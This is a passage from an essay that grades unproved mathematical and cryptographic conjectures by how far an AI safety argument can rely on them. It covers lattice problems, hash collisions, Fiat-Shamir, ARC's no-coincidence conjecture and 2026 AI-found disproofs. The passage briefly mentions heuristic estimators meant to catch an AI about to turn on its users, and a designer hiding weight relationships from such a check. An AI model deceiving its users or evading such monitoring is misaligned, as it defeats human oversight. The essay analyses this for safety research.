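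| Amount of data a general learner needs | Neuroscience | How few words children hear | Unknown amount of inherited knowledge |
| What a person values | Neuroscience | Dopamine signals together with behaviour | Different values can explain the same behaviour |
| A human advisor's rate of fatal errors | Psychology | Error rates in industry | The theorem needs zero; unfamiliar situations |
| Whether intelligence has a simple core | Evolution | Human success far from the ancestral environment; intelligent animals | Many broad innovations explain it equally well |
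| How common traps are | Evolution | Life's survival | Only survivors can observe; AI may be far more powerful than earlier learners |

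## Which unproved conjectures to rely on

Some assumptions in a safety argument are mathematical statements that nobody has proved. For example, a hash ties a file of weights to a proof only if nobody can find a second file with the same hash. Such files must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, so the assumption is that finding one would take too long. Nobody knows how to prove this for any practical hash function. Other safeguards against opponents with limited computing power, whether people or AI systems, also rest on conjectures about what is hard to compute.

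### P ≠ NP and lattice problems

P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in time limited by a fixed power of the question's length. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some questions in NP, whose "yes" answers have quickly checkable proofs, are not in P. Security proofs depend on this conjecture. For example, anyone with the public key can quickly check a digital signature, so if P = NP, anyone could also quickly forge one. A proof that forgery is hard would therefore prove P ≠ NP, which has been an open problem since 1971.

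P ≠ NP would not be enough to make signatures safe, because it only says that some cases are hard. Cryptographers need problems that are hard in nearly every random case. Many of the newer ones concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In a problem called learning with errors, the attacker has to find secret whole numbers *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on from equations such as

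13*s*₁ + 58*s*₂ ≈ 41 (mod 97),

where each right-hand side is off by a small random amount. Without these errors, two equations would normally settle two unknowns. With them, each step that eliminates an unknown also combines errors, which soon swamp the answer. For the best known attacks, the time grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

Failed attacks are part of the evidence for such conjectures. In 1991 the company RSA published large numbers for anyone to factor. By 2020 the largest one factored had 250 digits, while common keys have more than 600.

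Other evidence that P ≠ NP comes from the limits of known algorithms. In 3-SAT, the goal is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is true. Setting the variables by coin toss makes 7/8 of the clauses true on average, because a clause fails only if all three of its parts are false. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that a fast algorithm guaranteed to beat 7/8 by any fixed amount, even only on problems that have a full solution, would imply P = NP. In decades of work, researchers have found fast algorithms that reach 7/8 but none that beat it by a fixed amount. That would be a strange coincidence if P = NP, and many other problems have similar limits.

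Proven links between problems are also a reason to rely on a conjecture. Oded Regev (2005) proved that a fast method for solving random cases of learning with errors would give a fast quantum method for solving the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. So if no fast quantum method exists for those lattice problems, an attacker can't solve the random cases quickly either.

### What cryptographers ask of an assumption

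In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, Moni Naor (2003) preferred assumptions that a public test can refute. Someone publishes random problems, and if the assumption is false, a person with the right method can solve them and anyone can check the solutions. The assumption that factoring is hard can be tested this way, because anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. The knowledge-of-exponent assumption is roughly that anyone who can produce a certain pair of numbers must know the secret number that links them. No quick test can refute it, because a critic would have to show that a program produces the pair without containing the secret in any recoverable form.

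This matters for proofs of inference. Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs (2011) proved that the usual kind of security proof cannot derive the security of very short, non-interactive proofs of general computations from assumptions that pass Naor's test.

Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai (2016), in *Cryptographic Assumptions: A Position Paper*, added that an assumption should be simple and independent of the construction that uses it. Otherwise a designer could assume that the new scheme is secure. A public test could refute that assumption, but the security proof would be trivial and worthless. One form they recommend consists of a way to generate random problems, a quick check of solutions, and the claim that no fast algorithm solves more than a negligible share. Mathematicians can then study the problem without knowing the scheme.

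Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes (2007) argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* that even a proof from a good assumption may guarantee very little. Such a proof is normally a reduction, an algorithm that turns any attack on the scheme into a solution of the hard problem, and this algorithm may be slow. If the best known method for the problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the reduction multiplies an attacker's running time by 2⁶⁰, the theorem rules out only attacks of fewer than 2⁶⁸ steps, and a well-funded attacker could run more steps than that. The proofs can also be wrong. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the seven-year-old proof for OAEP, a widely used method of RSA encryption.

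Oded Goldreich (2006) defended rigorous analysis and blamed the criticism on misunderstandings of what the theory claims. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had already begun stating the loss in a reduction as a number in the 1990s, so that engineers could choose longer keys to compensate. Their practice answers the complaint about slow recipes. A safety argument for AI should follow it, because a theorem that only guarantees security "for large enough keys" doesn't specify a key length that an engineer can use.

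### Would the criteria have warned?

In 1897, Franz Mertens conjectured that a running score, *M*(*x*), always stays between −√*x* and √*x*. Each whole number up to *x* adds 1 to the score if it is a product of an even number of different primes, subtracts 1 if the number of primes is odd, and adds nothing if some prime divides it more than once. Computer calculations show that the conjecture holds up to 10¹⁶, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that it is false. Nobody has found a specific *x* at which it fails.

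George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, for every *x* above 1, at least half of the numbers up to *x* have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that this is false for some *x*. The smallest such *x*, found later, is 906,150,257.

Both conjectures were simple, could be refuted by a single example, and held in every computed case, so neither Naor's criterion nor Goldwasser and Kalai's would have given a reason to doubt them. Their consequences did. Albert Ingham showed in 1942 that either conjecture would imply infinitely many exact relations between the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed, and nobody knew of any reason for such relations to exist. The computed cases were weak evidence because the fluctuations of *M*(*x*) depend on the natural logarithm of *x*, which is only about 37 when *x* is 10¹⁶.

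SIDH, a key exchange that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011, is a more useful warning for designers. Two people start from the same elliptic curve, and each follows a secret route to another curve, which they publish. So that the routes combine into a shared key, each person also publishes where their route sends certain points. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used these points to recover the secret. They broke the weakest version of an SIDH-based candidate for a US standard in about an hour on a single processor core.

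Naor's criterion gave no warning here. Microsoft had offered prizes for breaking two small versions. Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto solved the smaller one in 2021, but they used a generic search, which revealed no special weakness. The larger one was still unsolved when Castryck and Decru published their attack, so the results were, if anything, reassuring. Goldwasser and Kalai's criterion did give a warning, since the problem included the extra points only because the protocol needed them. Christophe Petit had also shown in 2017 that such points weakened some variants. Finding a route without the extra points is still hard, as far as anyone knows.

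In many proof systems, a verifier sends random questions to a prover. The Fiat-Shamir heuristic has the prover calculate these questions by hashing everything sent so far, so the prover can send the whole proof as a single message and nobody has to be online to ask them. The security proof treats the hash function as if it returned truly random numbers. Goldwasser and Kalai showed in 2003 that the heuristic can fail whichever actual hash function is used, but for two decades the only known failures were in protocols designed to fail.

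Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov then broke a standard use of it in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025). They attacked a popular system for proving that a program was run correctly. They made the program calculate the same hash function, so that it could predict the questions. For any program and any desired output, they could build another program that does the same thing as the original and then "prove" that it gave that output.

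A customer who receives a proof of inference should therefore not let the operator choose how the network is written, or should require a hash function that the network's program is too shallow to compute. The assumption that this protocol stays secure with this hash function clearly fails the test of independence from the construction. Of the four failures, applying Goldwasser and Kalai's criterion could have exposed the two in cryptography, and checking the conjectures' consequences could have exposed the two in number theory.

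### Arguments that presume independence

A proof has to allow for the worst case, even if it is extremely unlikely. This requirement loosened Gross and colleagues' accuracy bounds for small transformers. Suppose a network's weights contain 10,000 small errors, each of which changes the output by 0.001. A proof that can't account for them individually must allow for a total change of 10. If the errors' signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 0.1.

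In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed making the second kind of estimate rigorous in its own way. If nobody has given a reason why two quantities *X* and *Y* are connected, the estimate for the average of *XY* is the average of *X* times the average of *Y*. Someone who finds a connection can add it as an argument, which changes the estimate. They use the term "heuristic estimator" for a program that takes a quantity and a list of arguments and returns such an estimate.

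They also listed properties that an estimator should have, such as that the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates. They knew of no estimator with all these properties and left open whether one exists. In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu said that one intended use is to notice when a network produces an output for an unusual internal reason, since this might reveal an AI that is about to turn on its users.

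The Mertens conjecture is a good test of the presumption of independence. If each nonzero step in the score were a coin toss, *M*(*x*) would have a standard deviation of about 0.78√*x* and would lie outside Mertens' limits for about a fifth of all large *x*. So the presumption correctly predicts that the conjecture is false, whereas 10¹⁶ computed cases suggest that it is true. But the presumption also predicts many failures below 10¹⁶, where there are none. The steps are connected through the zeta function, and a better estimate has to include that connection.

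The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also wants to know whether surprising facts always have reasons. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's observation that people believe some unproved statements because their falsehood would be an outrageous coincidence. Apparent exceptions tend to have explanations too. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are in a sense more common than those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, although the only proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

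The computational no-coincidence conjecture is a precise version for reversible circuits, which map strings of 3*n* bits to strings of the same length without losing information. Let *P* be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of this form. If each output were random, it would end in *n* zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so about 2ⁿ inputs would violate *P*. For *n* = 10, we would expect about 1,000 violations, and the chance of none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

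The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts every circuit with property *P* when given the right short piece of advice for that circuit, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. The advice is thus an explanation of why *P* holds. It can be weaker than a proof, because the program may also accept a few circuits that lack the property.

The main evidence for the conjecture is indirect. According to Neyman, the small circuits with property *P* in ARC's experiments had an obvious structure that explained it. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, says ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits had the property. He considers this very unlikely because it would contradict a much stronger conjecture that random reversible circuits look like random rearrangements. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows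 that, under one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

The conjecture does badly by Naor's criterion, however. If every property like *P* had a short proof, an ordinary proof checker would satisfy the conjecture. A refutation would therefore have to show that some such properties lack short proofs, which would imply P ≠ NP. Presenting one unexplained circuit would not be enough, because a proof that the circuit has property *P* would itself be an explanation. Neyman replied to this last point that someone might show that every checking program misses some circuit without identifying the circuit. ARC has said that its belief in its whole agenda depends at least partly on the conjecture.

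Work in 2025 moved from circuits towards neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proved that very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when the function in each unit averages zero over normally distributed values. An ordinary ReLU averages about 0.4, so its outputs for different inputs are correlated, but subtracting that average removes the correlation. A surprising regularity in such a network would then need an explanation, as it would in a random circuit.

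ARC has also tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs. According to *Low probability estimation*, methods that use a network's internals beat naive sampling, which cannot detect an event with probability below one over the number of samples. ARC now conjectures that a method that uses the network's structure can match or beat random sampling on anything sampling can estimate. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes the current goal as predictions that are certifiably no worse than sampling.

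Even if all these conjectures hold, they are not enough to complete a safety argument. They imply that explanations exist, but not that anyone can find them in a reasonable time. Trained weights also aren't random, because training creates relationships between them, and an attacker who knows which relationships the estimator checks for could hide others. A heuristic estimate can therefore help engineers decide where a network needs study, but it can't replace a worst-case bound against a hostile designer.

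### Conjectures about trained networks

Some claims about how networks generalise need no conjecture. If a network makes errors on 5% of 10,000 fresh test images, a standard theorem bounds its error rate on further images from the same source at 6.4%, with at least 95% confidence. People rely on conjectures to predict the error rate before training, or when the source changes.

A network that fits its training data can still fail on new data. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) showed this by training ordinary image classifiers on random labels. The networks learned the training labels perfectly, although nothing in those labels could help with new images. A true conjecture about when networks do well on new data must therefore include an assumption about the data. Kosoy told Petillo that one network provably cannot learn another efficiently in some situations, yet networks often succeed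 on real problems. Presumably the real world has some property that makes it learnable, but nobody has described that property mathematically. Until someone does, the conjecture is too vague for Naor's test.

Versions of these conjectures precise enough to test have often failed or needed revision. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it than on the original. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published formulas for how a language model's error falls with its size and training data, and concluded that most extra computing power should go into larger models. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

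These formulas are useful for planning, and they hold up every day in networks in ordinary use. But they are summaries of measurements, and no reduction links them to other problems. Refuting one would not refute the others, whereas a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would overturn thousands of results. That connection is why complexity theorists can trust P ≠ NP more than any one of its consequences. An engineer should treat a conjecture about generalisation like a coefficient of friction and measure it again in each new setting.

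### When AI systems attack the conjectures

Until 2026, when a conjecture had no known counterexample, that mostly meant no person had found one. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which proposed a limit on how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said that people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that experts spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. A conjecture that has stood for decades may therefore have faced few serious attempts to disprove it.

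Attacks on conjectures have also become cheap. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published by OpenAI in August 2026, includes a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, a long-standing claim about when an algebra determines the group it was built from. OpenAI says finding all ten results cost roughly $2,000. Another of the results strengthened the case for relying on lattice conjectures by showing that even a rough approximation to the closest lattice point is hard to find in the worst case, though lattice cryptography depends on still rougher approximations being hard to find.

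On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which many theorems about approximation assume. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

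The warning proved right within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one had undermined two others that built on it, and revised fourteen more. Kevin Buzzard, who checked thirty in his field of number theory, thought seven were relevant, and only one of the thirty had a Lean proof. He had earlier told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to bridge gaps in long proofs with plausible filler. An unformalised AI proof is a reason to investigate, but a safety argument should not rely on it as a theorem.

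Even a Lean proof settles only the statement written in Lean. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and released a Lean proof with it. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the mismatch is probably not fatal, but no computer had checked the argument in the paper.

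#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The most serious case for complexity theory came on 26 October, when OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic published its own a day later, in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. It says that solving 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* above zero. Because 3-SAT puzzles can be converted into ReLU networks, ETH implies that a complete verifier needs exponential time for some networks. Daniel Lokshtanov told WIRED that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

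Both companies released Lean proofs. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, explains that OpenAI's covers a running time of about 2 to the power

*n*(log log *n*)²/√(log *n*),

up to a constant in the exponent. This exponent eventually grows more slowly than any multiple of *n*, which is all that a refutation requires. "Eventually" can be very late. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, then for more than a handful of variables the exponent drops below *n* only when *n* exceeds 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Below that, simply trying every combination would be faster. The accompanying manuscript claims a better exponent, with log log *n* not squared, but the Lean proof does not cover it.

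People still have to check that the formal definitions match ordinary 3-SAT and ordinary computers. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams are organising a review and wrote that their role should not count as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported no result as of 7 November.

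If the refutation holds, it would not affect P ≠ NP, because the new running time is still far above any fixed power of *n*. Verifying networks would remain NP-complete, and the refutation would not provide a faster verifier, since describing a network's arithmetic as a 3-SAT puzzle takes many more variables than the network has units. But it would count against the criteria. ETH was simple and independent of any construction, hundreds of papers had explored its consequences, and it would have met Kosoy's standard of evidence comparable to the main conjectures of complexity theory. Naor's test could not apply, because no finite set of puzzles can contradict a claim about how running time grows. The visible warnings were that Williams, a leading expert, had long doubted ETH, and that the best 3-SAT algorithms kept improving, from about 1.33ⁿ steps in 1999 to about 1.31ⁿ a decade or so later.

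#### Lattices after the first AI attacks

On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, for some problems on module lattices. Module lattices have a repeating algebraic pattern that makes keys shorter, and two US encryption standards use them. The algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any fixed power of the key length but far slower than exponentially. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of independent cryptographers judged that, at the sizes in use, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already infeasible. It also needs a large quantum computer.

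As with SIDH, the weakness lies in structure that designers added for convenience. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without that structure, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. A failed search is stronger evidence if the search was likely to find any existing weakness. Suppose someone gives a conjecture a 5% chance of being false, and an AI search then finds no flaw. The chance drops to about 2.6% if the search would find an existing flaw half the time, but only to about 4.5% if it would find one a tenth of the time.

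Researchers could estimate that detection rate, as they would a monitor's, by planting weaknesses in new schemes. Old failures such as SIDH are less suitable, because the published attacks are probably in the model's training data. The failed attempts also have to be public. OpenAI's October results came from about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland wants the company to publish the ones its model could not solve (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). In a safety argument, the opponent may be an AI more capable than any that has attacked the conjecture so far, so even a good record of failed AI attacks will go out of date.

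CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break both. Engineers can't simply multiply the two schemes' chances of failure, because a better mathematician, human or artificial, threatens both. CIRG also calls for systems in which engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly. A safety argument can likewise state what must happen if one of its conjectures is disproved.

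### The conjectures graded

The order below is a judgement from the evidence available in early December 2026, with the best-supported conjecture first.

| Conjecture | Best support | Main doubt | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Thousands of equivalent problems; algorithms stop where hardness theorems begin | Says nothing about typical cases | As background, since security needs more |
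| Nobody can find two files with the same SHA-256 hash | Public attacks since 2001 have failed; easy to test | No link to other hard problems; older hash functions fell | Tying weights to a proof |
| Learning with errors is hard without extra structure | Regev's reduction; failed attacks by people and AI | Short record of AI attacks | Long-term keys and signatures |
| Module-lattice problems are hard | Practical attacks are far out of reach | The quantum attack of November 2026 may improve | In a hybrid, with a plan for replacement |
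| Fiat-Shamir is safe with a good hash function and an honestly chosen program | Long use without a practical break | The 2025 attack; the assumption depends on the construction | Proofs of inference for a program fixed in advance |
| Computational no-coincidence | Small circuits; Gowers's informal principle | Very hard to refute; explanations may be impossible to find | Guiding research |
| Trained networks stay accurate in new conditions | Many measured cases | No precise statement; measured failures | Only with fresh measurements and wide margins |
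| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 27 years of failed attacks | Two claimed refutations with Lean proofs | None until the review ends |
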